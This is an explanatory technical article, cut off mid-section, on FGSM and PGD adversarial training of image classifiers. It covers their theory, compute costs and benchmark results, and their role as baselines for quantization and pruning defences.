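# FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training as Baselines for Defences on Compressed Neural Networks

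## What FGSM, PGD, adversarial training and network compression are

Adversarial training makes neural networks harder to fool by training them on inputs that an attack has altered to mislead them, paired with the correct answers. These inputs commonly come from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which alters an image in one step, or projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps and needs more computation with each one. Network compression is meant to shrink a network until it fits on a phone, a camera or a microcontroller. Since 2017, several research groups have proposed compression itself as a defence against attack, mainly in the form of quantization, which stores numbers with few bits. To show that it works, they have usually compared it with FGSM training, PGD training or both.

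### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a network misclassifies it. A person still sees the same thing in the altered image. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits the term to Christian Szegedy and colleagues. In 2013, they and a second group independently found a way to produce such images by following gradients.

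The limit requires a measure of distance. Studies of compressed networks mostly use the maximum norm, written ℓ∞, which takes the size of a change to be the largest change in any single pixel value. Under a perturbation budget ε the attacker may move every value up or down by at most ε:

‖x′ − x‖∞ = maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

Changing each pixel by a few brightness levels can be enough to fool a network. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows why, using a linear unit with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m. If each input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the unit's output rises by εmn. A larger image has more inputs, so the same ε has a larger effect. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. With m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the output rises by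 about 0.96.

The fraction 8/255 comes from how computers store images. Each value in an ordinary image file is an integer from 0 to 255, and researchers often rescale these values to run from 0 to 1 before feeding them to a network. Papers give budgets on either scale, and sometimes on both. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale for CIFAR-10 and ε = 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale for the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. On a common scale, the MNIST budget is more than nine times the CIFAR-10 budget.

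| Budget as printed | Pixel scale | As a fraction of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 to 255 | 8/255 |
| 0.031 | 0 to 1 | 7.9/255 |
| 0.1 | 0 to 1 | 25.5/255 |
| 0.3 | 0 to 1 | 76.5/255 |

Some papers divide by 256 instead of 255, which makes no practical difference, but preprocessing can make a large one. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, but on images already rescaled to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so their 0.1 is not equivalent to 25.5/255 on the original pixel scale. There is also an upper limit on useful values of ε. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker allowed to change each pixel by more than half the range can turn any image uniformly grey, which makes reliable classification impossible.

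### FGSM, PGD and adversarial training

FGSM and PGD are attacks that change an image x to raise the loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is high when a network with parameters θ gives a poor answer for x, whose correct label is y. Training instead changes θ to lower the loss. The attacks use the gradient ∇ₓL, which measures how fast the loss changes as each pixel value increases.

FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses only the sign of each entry:

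x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Suppose three pixel values have gradient entries of 0.7, −0.002 and 0.03, and the budget is 8/255. FGSM moves them by +8, −8 and +8 levels. The second value moves as far as the first, despite its tiny gradient, because the maximum norm limits each value's change separately. The attacker then clips any value that has left the valid pixel range. For logistic regression, this is the most damaging change the budget allows, and it would be for any model with a loss linear in the image. A deep network's loss is nonlinear, so the gradient at the starting image may be a poor guide to the loss 8/255 away. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast and is not guaranteed to find the best perturbation.

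Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found that the loss can curve especially sharply near the data points in networks trained on single-step attacks. To get around this, their R+FGSM attack takes a small random step first and computes the gradient from there. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, use half the perturbation budget for each step. With a budget of 8/255, each pixel value first moves 4 levels up or down at random, then 4 levels in the direction of the gradient's sign, for a total change of −8, 0 or +8 levels.

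Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, draw the starting point differently, in a version usually labelled FGSM-RS. Each value starts anywhere between −ε and +ε with equal probability, takes one signed step of size α, and returns to the nearest limit if it has overshot:

δ₀ ~ Uniform(−ε, ε)
δ = clip(δ₀ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ₀, y)), −ε, ε)

With ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, a pixel value that starts 5 levels below the original and steps up ends 5 levels above it. One that starts 3 levels above the original and steps up reaches 13 and is clipped to 8. Every value therefore ends between 2 and 8 levels from the original, whereas plain FGSM moves each one by the full 8.

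PGD repeats the signed step K times, recomputing the gradient at each new point:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The symbol Π stands for projection, which returns a point to the nearest point within the budget. Under the maximum norm, this is again clipping. (Mądry and colleagues' formula gives the gradient at x, but it should be at xᵗ, and Lin and colleagues' formula for R+FGSM has a similar error.) The usual version starts at a random point; without the random start, it is called the Basic Iterative Method or I-FGSM. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255 and tested against twenty, commonly written as PGD-7 and PGD-20. The number of steps is only a rough guide to an attack's strength, because the loss often stops rising after a few steps and a badly chosen step size can make the remaining steps ineffective.

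Adversarial training puts such an attack inside the training process. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a contest between two optimizations:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which FGSM and PGD solve approximately. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered images. Before this formula was introduced, Szegedy and colleagues had already trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, but they generated the adversarial images with a slow general-purpose optimizer. Goodfellow and colleagues made the practice fast enough to be practical by using FGSM, and gave the clean and adversarial losses equal weight. Mądry and colleagues then replaced FGSM with PGD, which requires much more computation.

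### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a named attack and budget. If a network classifies 8,500 of 10,000 test images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 4,000 of those, its clean accuracy is 85% and its robust accuracy is 45%. *RobustMQ* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of quantized networks, also reports the loss as a share of clean accuracy, which here is 40/85, or 47%. Robust accuracy and relative loss can rank networks differently, because a network with low clean accuracy can lose only a small share of it and still have low robust accuracy.

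Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because an image that the network still classifies correctly under attack may have an adversarial version nearby that the attack missed. The measurement therefore depends on how much the attacker knows and how well the attack searches.

In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the target network's own parameters and gradients. Few real attackers have these, but NIST explains that tests assume they do in order to cover the worst case. A black-box attacker has little more than the network's answers to queries, and sometimes not even those. Such an attacker can use a transfer attack, which builds adversarial examples on a substitute network and applies them to the target. Mądry and colleagues used three kinds of substitute: a second copy trained in the same way, a copy trained only on clean images, and a network of a different design.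 For a compressed network, the uncompressed original is also an obvious substitute.

White-box attacks should do at least as much damage as transfer attacks, because the attacker has access to the network itself. When they do less, the likely cause is gradient masking, in which the network's gradients are a poor guide to finding adversarial examples and measured robustness exceeds real robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists other warning signs: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, a much larger budget does not help the attacker, and an unlimited budget, which should defeat any classifier, still leaves some images correctly classified.

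High confidence alone can cause gradient masking. When a network assigns almost all probability to the correct class, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no gradient to follow. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed that dividing such a network's output scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, restored the gradients and lowered its measured robustness.

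They designed AutoAttack to address this and badly tuned attacks in general. It combines four attacks and needs no tuning by hand. Two are versions of PGD that begin with a large step and halve it when progress stalls. One of these maximizes cross-entropy, and the other maximizes a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's scores. The third attack, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random with up to 5,000 queries per image and uses no gradients, which makes it useful for detecting gradient masking. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2024) labels AutoAttack a black-box attack, but three of its four parts are white-box.

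### Quantization and pruning

Neural networks usually train with 32-bit floating-point numbers. Quantization replaces these with integers of a few bits. By the account of Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory for stored values by a factor of 4 and the cost of matrix multiplication by a factor of 16. The commonest scheme is uniform quantization, with evenly spaced levels:

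q = clamp(round(x / s) + z, 0, 2ᵇ − 1)
x̂ = s · (q − z)

Here b is the number of bits, and the scale s is the gap between neighbouring levels. The offset z is an integer that lets the scheme represent zero exactly. The clamp sets values outside the available range to the nearest end of that range. The second line converts the stored integer q back into an approximate value x̂.

Two bits give four levels. To cover the range from 0 to 1, set s = 1/3 and z = 0, so that the levels are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Three activations (the values that a layer passes on to the next) then come out as follows:

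| Activation | x / s | Integer stored | Value restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 0.45 | 1.35 | 1 | 0.33 | −0.12 |
| 1.30 | 3.90 | 3 | 1.00 | −0.30 |

The errors in the top two rows come from rounding and cannot exceed half the scale. The error in the bottom row comes from clamping. A larger scale would reduce it but make rounding coarser everywhere else.

The example also shows why quantization might work as a defence and why it might backfire. If an attack moves the middle activation from 0.45 to 0.48, the restored value is still 0.33, so the perturbation disappears. If the attack moves it to 0.52, the restored value jumps to 0.67, so a change of 0.07 becomes a change of 0.33.

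Designers can quantize weights, activations or both. W4A4 means 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations. Weights are easier to quantize because they stay fixed after training. Activations change with every input, so engineers estimate their range from a small calibration dataset, as *Cat* (2025) describes. The choice also matters for robustness, because a network with only its weights quantized still responds smoothly to small changes in the image, while quantizing activations makes the response change in steps.

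Post-training quantization (PTQ) rounds the values in a trained network without retraining it. Nagel and colleagues find this sufficient in most cases at 8 bits. With fewer bits, the accumulated errors often reduce accuracy too much, so engineers use quantization-aware training (QAT), which simulates the rounding in the forward pass during training or fine-tuning so that the weights can adapt to it. Like any training, QAT requires time, labelled data and a search for good settings.

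QAT has to get past one obstacle. A staircase is flat between its jumps, so the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere and no training signal passes back through it. The straight-through estimator (STE) ignores the problem: it rounds in the forward pass and, when computing gradients, treats rounding as the identity. Lin and colleagues write it as

y = x + stop_gradient[Quantize(x) − x]

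The value of y is the rounded value, but the bracketed term counts as a constant in differentiation, so the derivative of y with respect to x is 1.

The staircase shape of rounding also affects attacks. An attacker who differentiates rounded activations gets a gradient of zero, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged and robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. This is the simplest form of gradient masking, and it makes the network look invulnerable. Athalye and colleagues get around it by replacing the operation that causes it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass only. The STE is a special case of this technique. The resulting gradients are inexact, and they warn that the attack often needs more steps to succeed.

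Pruning, the other form of compression covered here, removes weights or whole channels from a network. A pruned network still has ordinary gradients because pruning adds no step function.

### Why a defence needs a baseline

If a 4-bit network keeps 45% robust accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255, judging that result requires knowing what the same network would have achieved with ordinary adversarial training. The comparison must use the same network because Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks withstand attacks better, so a defence tested on a large network can score higher because of the network's size. The comparison must also use the same attack. Croce and Hein retested more than 50 published models with their own attacks and obtained lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all cases but one, so a figure copied from an earlier paper is an unreliable baseline.

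It can be hard to tell how much of a quantized network's robustness comes from quantization, because the training pipeline may already include adversarial training. Li and colleagues traced contradictory findings about low-bit networks to differences in whether, and at which stage, researchers had included it. If a quantized network started from adversarially trained weights, its robustness may come from those weights, so measuring the contribution of quantization requires a comparison with the same weights at full precision.

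FGSM training takes little computation and PGD training takes much more, so together they also show how much robustness existing methods achieve for a given amount of computation. There is little reason to use a new defence that takes longer to train than PGD training and resists attacks less well, unless it has another advantage, such as higher clean accuracy or a smaller network.

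## How single-step and multi-step adversarial training work, and what theory predicts

FGSM training and PGD training share the min-max goal of Mądry and colleagues, which is to minimize ρ(θ), the average loss when every image carries its worst perturbation within the budget. A small ρ(θ) guarantees that no attack within the budget can succeed, because even the worst perturbation leaves the loss low. But neither method computes the maximum loss. Each trains on the perturbation its attack finds, where the loss is at most the maximum. Both methods therefore minimize a lower bound on ρ(θ), which helps only if the attack keeps finding losses close to the maximum as the weights change.

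### The two training loops

One update of FGSM training has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of images x with labels y.
2. Run the batch through the network, backpropagate the loss to the pixels, and set δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).
3. Clip x + δ to the valid pixel range, run it through the network, and compute the loss against the original labels.
4. Backpropagate that loss to the weights and update θ.

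PGD training changes only step 2. It draws a random δ within the budget, then takes K signed gradient steps of size α, clipping δ to the budget after each one. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network.

Mądry and colleagues use one random start per batch, since each image gets a new one in the next epoch (pass through the training data).

In both loops, step 4 treats δ as a constant. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so gradient descent cannot account for how the attack will change with the weights. Each update lowers the loss at the current adversarial example, and the attack then computes a new one using the updated weights.

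### What Mądry and colleagues proved and what they observed

Adversarial training lowers the loss at one perturbed image in order to lower the maximum loss over all allowed perturbations. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem. If the loss is continuously differentiable and exactly one perturbation δ maximizes it, the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to θ equals the gradient of the loss at that δ. Training on the worst-case image is then gradient descent on the maximum loss.

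Neural networks do not meet these conditions, as the paper acknowledges. Common components such as ReLU units make the loss non-differentiable at some points, and PGD finds local maxima rather than global ones. The paper argues that training will almost never land exactly on a non-differentiable point, and that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region, so the update at least makes progress in that region.

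Their appendix also claims, incorrectly, that the gradient at any maximizer gives a direction of descent, even when several maximizers tie. For example, let the loss be θδ with δ between −1 and 1, so that the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ is a maximizer. The gradient with respect to θ at δ = 1 is 1, so a descent step decreases θ, but any move away from zero increases |θ|. The theorem therefore supports PGD training only when there is a single maximizer and the attack finds it.

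The rest of the evidence is experimental. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starting points around MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, including 100,000 restarts on each of a few images. The loss levelled off after a few steps, and the final values clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. The maxima were about as far apart as random pairs of points within the perturbation budget, so PGD had found many different perturbations that were about equally harmful. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does. They did not rule out isolated higher maxima that gradient methods miss.

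*On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) offers a way to check how well an attack has done on a single image. Its score, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), works out under the maximum norm as

c(x′) = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨x′ − x, g⟩

where g is the loss gradient at the attacked image x′, ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. The score is how much more the attacker could gain within the budget if the loss were a straight line from x′ onwards. A score of zero means the gradient offers no further improvement, though a higher maximum may still exist elsewhere.

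### A linear classifier: one step is enough

A classifier with weights w = (2, −1) and no offset predicts +1 when its score w · x is positive. The input x = (0.3, 0.1) has the true label +1 and a score of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The loss rises when the first value falls and the second rises, so FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves the input to (0.2, 0.2). The score drops to 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.

PGD cannot cause a larger drop than FGSM here. The gradient has the same signs everywhere, so every step moves the input toward the same corner of the allowed region, and clipping keeps it there. The drop of 0.3 is ε‖w‖₁ = 0.1 × (2 + 1), the largest that any allowed perturbation can cause. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) proves that the same holds for every linear model under the maximum norm, so multi-step training reduces to FGSM training.

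For logistic regression, this turns the min-max problem into an ordinary minimization of

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w · x + b)))

where b is the offset. Training can lower this loss only by giving the correct answer a larger margin relative to the size of the weights. A lower FGSM loss always means a lower worst-case loss, because for this model they are the same number.

### A curved loss: one step can mislead

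Now suppose that only one pixel value can change, by at most 1, and that a change of δ raises the loss by

L(δ) = δ − 0.8δ²

At δ = 0 the slope is positive, so FGSM steps to δ = 1, which overshoots the peak and raises the loss by only 0.20. PGD with steps of 0.25, starting from zero for simplicity, goes to 0.25 and then 0.5, where the rise is 0.30. The slope is still positive there, so PGD steps to 0.75, where the rise is again 0.30, and then alternates between these two points. The maximum rise is 0.3125, at δ = 0.625. The FOSC score is 1.2 at the FGSM point, 0.1 at δ = 0.5 and zero at the peak.

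If δ can be at most 0.5, the loss rises up to that limit, so FGSM finds the maximum exactly. This is why Mądry and colleagues consider FGSM a reasonable attack to train against when the budget ε is small.

Comparing four networks whose losses respond differently to the same pixel shows how this affects training. PGD takes four steps of 0.25, starting from zero.

| Rise in loss | Under FGSM | Under PGD | True maximum |
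|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25δ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| δ − 0.8δ² | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.3125 |
| 4δ − 4δ² | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

FGSM training assigns a lower loss to δ − 0.8δ² than to 0.25δ, although the worst-case loss of δ − 0.8δ² is higher. PGD training ranks the two correctly. The last row shows a more serious failure, in which a network that goes from δ to 4δ − 4δ² removes its entire FGSM loss but gains no robustness. Its loss now peaks at δ = 0.5 and returns to its starting value at the point FGSM reaches. The FGSM loop does not prevent this because step 3 never measures the loss at the peak.

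Tramèr and colleagues made the same argument for networks in general. They showed that a sufficiently flexible network can minimize the FGSM training loss either by having a low loss for all perturbations within the budget or by having a loss surface on which FGSM finds only weak perturbations. They called the second outcome a degenerate minimum.

They found signs of it in an ImageNet classifier trained on a one-step attack that resembles FGSM but steps towards the class the network considers least likely. (ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.) On an ordinary network, the one-step attack achieved 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found, compared with 7% on the adversarially trained network. The average cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, fell from 0.13 to 0.02.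 The average gradient was larger than before (0.17 against 0.10), as it is at δ = 0 in the last row of the table, so the loss surface had not simply become flat. Undefended networks could also easily classify images with perturbations computed on the trained network, so training had weakened the attack itself.

The theory therefore predicts that FGSM and PGD training should give similar results at small budgets and may diverge at large ones. Experiments on CIFAR-10 in *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) fit this prediction. The two kinds of training were within 0.2 points of each other at 2/255, but at 8/255 the FGSM-trained network had no robustness left against PGD. The theory does not predict when in training the loss surface will bend, or whether it will bend at all. PGD training could in principle fail too, because the surface could curve between its steps, though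 more and smaller steps leave less distance for this to happen.

### Counting the cost in passes

A forward-backward pass runs a batch through the network and backpropagates once. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) note that the gradient for the pixels takes about as much computation as the gradient for the weights, so computing either one counts as one pass.

| Training method | Passes to build δ | Passes to update θ | Total per batch | Relative to FGSM |
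|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| PGD-2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| PGD-7 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| PGD-10 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 5.5 |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which make 391 batches of up to 128. One epoch takes 391 passes with ordinary training, 782 with FGSM and 3,128 with PGD-7. Wong and colleagues describe PGD training with K steps as K times slower than ordinary training, but this leaves out the pass that updates the weights. In their timings, an epoch of PGD-7 took 4.1 times as long as an epoch of FGSM, close to the ratio of 4 expected when that pass is included.

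The table gives the compute for one batch, so total compute also depends on how many epochs each method needs. A paper that describes its baseline only as "PGD training" omits the number of attack steps, which determines most of the compute.

### FGSM-RS, N-FGSM and Free training

Researchers have proposed many methods that aim to match the robustness of PGD training with nearly as little computation as FGSM training. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty of them. FGSM-RS, N-FGSM and Free training are among the simplest, and many later methods build on them.

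De Jorge and colleagues put most single-step attacks into one formula:

δ = ψ(η + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)))

Here η is the starting offset, and ψ either clips the result to the budget or leaves it alone. With a budget of 8/255, the usual settings are as follows, in brightness levels:

| Method | Starting offset η | Step α | Clip to budget? | Largest possible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0 | 8 | Not needed | 8 |
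| R+FGSM | −4 or +4 | 4 | Not needed | 8 |
| FGSM-RS | −8 to +8, uniform | 10 | Yes | 8 |
| N-FGSM | −16 to +16, uniform | 8 | No | 24 |

All four take two passes per batch, because drawing random numbers costs almost nothing.

The details of the random start matter. When Wong and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with ten random seeds, R+FGSM gave an average robust accuracy of 35% with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs worked and others failed. A uniform start with a full-sized step gave an average of 86%, with a standard deviation below one point.

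Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggest that training examples need to cover the whole perturbation budget. FGSM and R+FGSM change each pixel value by exactly 0 or ±ε, so their training examples include no changes in between. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that the random start helps by making perturbations smaller, not more diverse. The start often moves a pixel value in the opposite direction to the gradient step, so the step ends short of the limit. The paper proves that this makes the average perturbation smaller than FGSM's, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. With FGSM-RS's usual step of 1.25ε, the root-mean-square change per pixel value is about 0.89ε, or 7.1 levels instead of 8.

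N-FGSM is hard to reconcile with that explanation, because its perturbations are larger than FGSM's and it still avoids the collapse. De Jorge and colleagues treat the noise as data augmentation rather than part of the attack. N-FGSM adds noise of up to 2ε to each pixel value, computes the gradient at the noisy image, and takes a full step of ε from there. It then updates the weights using the resulting image, without clipping it back to within ε of the original.

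De Jorge and colleagues object to clipping because it can remove much of the attack's gradient step. Suppose random noise raises a pixel value by 6 levels and the gradient step would raise it by another 8. Clipping the total change at 8 leaves only 2 levels of the step, so most of the final change is noise. Without clipping, the value rises by 14 levels and keeps the whole step. They also found that the loss surface stayed smooth after N-FGSM training but became distorted after FGSM training, and concluded that strong noise seems to act as an implicit penalty on curvature. They base this conclusion on observations of trained networks and offer no proof.

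Free training, by Shafahi and colleagues, saves passes in a different way. A backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can continue to the pixels at little extra cost, so one pass can serve both the training and the attack:

1. Draw a batch, and keep the perturbation δ left over from the previous batch.
2. Run x + δ through the network and backpropagate once, to both the weights and the pixels.
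3. Update the weights with the first gradient, and set δ ← clip(δ + ε · sign(∇ₓL), −ε, ε) with the second.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the same batch until it has had m turns, then move on.

Shafahi and colleagues divide the number of passes through the dataset by m to keep the total number of updates constant. With m = 8, a budget of 200 epochs becomes 25 passes through the data, with each batch used eight times in a row. These replays replace PGD's steps, but the weights change between them, so each perturbation is one update out of date. A larger m gives stronger perturbations, but they found that it also lowers clean accuracy. Repetition is part of the cause, since clean accuracy fell even when they replayed batches with no attack.

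Each update in Free training takes one pass, the same as in ordinary training, but Free training often needs more updates. In de Jorge and colleagues' comparison, it ran for 96 epochs, against 30 for the single-step methods. FGSM training takes two passes per update, so Free training used (96 × 1)/(30 × 2) = 1.6 times as many passes in total. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still uses Free training for all its adversarially trained models.

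Free training is also relevant to the dispute about random starts. Its δ starts at zero and moves by exactly ε before clipping, so each pixel's perturbation can only be −ε, 0 or +ε. Wong and colleagues blame the restriction to these values for the failure of R+FGSM, yet Free training often produces robust networks. Training perturbations therefore don't strictly need to cover the whole budget.

### Settings that change a baseline

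"FGSM training" and "PGD training" can refer to quite different procedures in different papers, and step size alone can determine whether training works. Wong and colleagues varied the step in FGSM-RS from 1/255 to 16/255 with a budget of 8/255. Robustness improved as the step increased to 10/255, but steps above 11/255 led to catastrophic overfitting and a robust accuracy of zero. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) gives each image its own step, smaller where the gradient is large. Its average step was 10.8/255, compared with 8/255 for the fixed-step baseline, which suggests that long steps cause problems only on some images.

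In PGD, the step size and the number of steps together determine how far a perturbation can move. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained with 40 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3, so a pixel's perturbation that starts at −0.3 can get no further than +0.1. With 7 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, one that starts at −8/255 can reach +6/255. Halving the step size without adding steps would weaken the attack considerably, but it would still be called PGD-7.

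The budget ε can also vary. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found that networks trained on one-step attacks with a single ε became robust only to that ε. They instead drew a new ε for each image, between 0 and 16 levels, with small values more likely. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, call the problem epsilon overfitting. In one network trained at 8/255, accuracy under FGSM dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. A loss surface bent around one particular step would produce this pattern.

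Their method, SORA, draws a random step for each pixel value, up to a limit that depends on the curvature of the loss. It estimates the curvature by comparing the gradients before and after the step, which training already computes. The limit is α₀/(1 − v), up to a fixed cap, where α₀ is a constant and v is a running average of the second gradient relative to the first. For example, the curve δ − 0.8δ² has a slope of 1 at the start and −0.6 at δ = 1, so v = −0.6. With α₀ = 1, the limit is 1/1.6 = 0.625, which is where the curve peaks.

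Including clean images in adversarial training changes what the network learns to do well. Mądry and colleagues train only on perturbed images. Kurakin and colleagues perturb 16 images in each batch of 32 and weight each of those by 0.3, so perturbed images make up only 23% of the total weight in the loss. Their network's accuracy on clean images fell by less than one point. A defence can more easily claim better clean accuracy than adversarial training if the baseline was trained without clean images.

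FGSM normally uses the true label to compute the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained this way could classify FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. They concluded that the networks can infer the true label from the perturbation, an effect they call label leaking, and recommended attacks that do not use the true label.

Other methods keep the attack and change the loss in step 3. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) replaces the loss with an upper bound that also penalizes any change in the network's output scores between the clean and the perturbed image. The bound applies only to the perturbation the attack found, which may not be the worst one in the budget, so it does not give the guarantee that an exact maximum would.

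Network size limits all of these methods. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some predicted the same class for every image, even though the same networks classified accurately after ordinary training. A PGD baseline trained from scratch on a heavily compressed network may therefore do badly because the network is too small, and a defence that beats it might not beat PGD training on a network large enough for PGD training to work.

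## Controlled comparisons of robustness and training time

Researchers who propose a faster adversarial training method usually choose their own network, schedule and number of epochs, so a better score may have little to do with the method itself. Pan and Yao built the FastAT Benchmark to remove these differences. They reimplemented every method in one codebase and trained the same full-precision networks for 100 epochs with the same optimizer, batch size and learning-rate schedule. They used no images beyond the standard training set. Each result is the mean of three runs with different random seeds.

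### The CIFAR-10 results

For CIFAR-10, the network is ResNet-18, a common 18-layer design, and the perturbation budget is 8/255 in both training and testing. Pan and Yao held back 1,000 training images, attacked them with PGD-10 after every epoch, and kept the version of the network that best withstood the attack.

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Training time (s) |
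|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17 | 37.28 | 1,996 |
| FGSM-RS | 77.66 | 43.09 | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59 | 47.77 | 1,941 |
| NuAT | 80.98 | 50.10 | 2,937 |
| PGD | 85.35 | 44.33 | 6,954 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36 | 50.49 | 7,027 |

NuAT is a single-step method that also penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. It was the most robust of the 18 single-step methods on CIFAR-10.

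Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training in much less training time. This is true for plain PGD training: 14 of the 18 single-step methods exceed its robust accuracy of 44.33%, and N-FGSM does so by more than three points in 28% of the training time. None of them exceeds PGD training with weight averaging, though NuAT comes within 0.4 points in 42% of the training time. The conclusion therefore depends on which version of PGD training is the fair comparison, which in turn depends on whether the single-step methods also used weight averaging.

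### Which methods used weight averaging

Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging to every method so that it would favour none, but their tables list PGD training both with and without it, so plain PGD training was evidently an exception.

There is good evidence that the single-step methods used averaging. Pan (2026), *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, a follow-up with the same protocol, says that averaging rescued the benchmark's FGSM result. The memory figures also support this. FGSM, FGSM-RS, N-FGSM and averaged PGD training all peaked at 1.39 GB on CIFAR-10, while plain PGD training peaked at 1.30 GB, the lowest of all 21 methods. Averaging needs a second copy of the weights, so we would expect this pattern if only plain PGD training did not use it.

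The favourable comparison is thus between single-step training with averaging and PGD training without it. When both use averaging, the best single-step methods come close to but do not match PGD training on CIFAR-10, in less than half the time.

The ranking of methods also depends on the test attack. Seven single-step methods score higher than averaged PGD training under PGD-50, but none does under AutoAttack. One of the seven, LIET, limits how much information about the correct label leaks into the training perturbations. It leads averaged PGD training by 1.8 points under PGD-50 and trails it by 0.5 under AutoAttack. The discrepancy is larger for SSAT, another single-step method, which drops from 51.46% under PGD-50 to 38.33% under AutoAttack. This moves it from five points above plain PGD training to six points below.

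### Robust overfitting

Averaging raised the robust accuracy of PGD training by 6.2 points and its running time by 1%. Such a large gain was possible because PGD training has its own weakness, robust overfitting, which Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter documented in 2020. Partway through training, often soon after the learning rate drops, robust accuracy on test images peaks and starts to fall, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. Test robustness declines gradually, by several points, whereas catastrophic overfitting removes nearly all robustness at once.

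The simple remedy is early stopping, which uses the network from the epoch with the best validation robustness. Pan and Yao did this for every method, including plain PGD training, which still reached only 44.33%. You and Lee trained the same kind of network for the same number of epochs against a 10-step attack, also with early stopping, and got 48.33%.

The learning-rate schedules may account for part of that difference. You and Lee divided the rate by ten at epochs 70 and 85. Robust accuracy usually jumps after a sudden cut, before overfitting begins, and early stopping can keep the weights from that peak. Pan and Yao lowered the rate gradually, so the network may have begun to overfit before the rate was low enough for its weights to settle. Neither study tested this explanation.

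Weight averaging gives early stopping a better set of networks to choose from. After each update, the benchmark's averaged weights w̄ move slightly towards the current weights w:

w̄ ← 0.9995 w̄ + 0.0005 w

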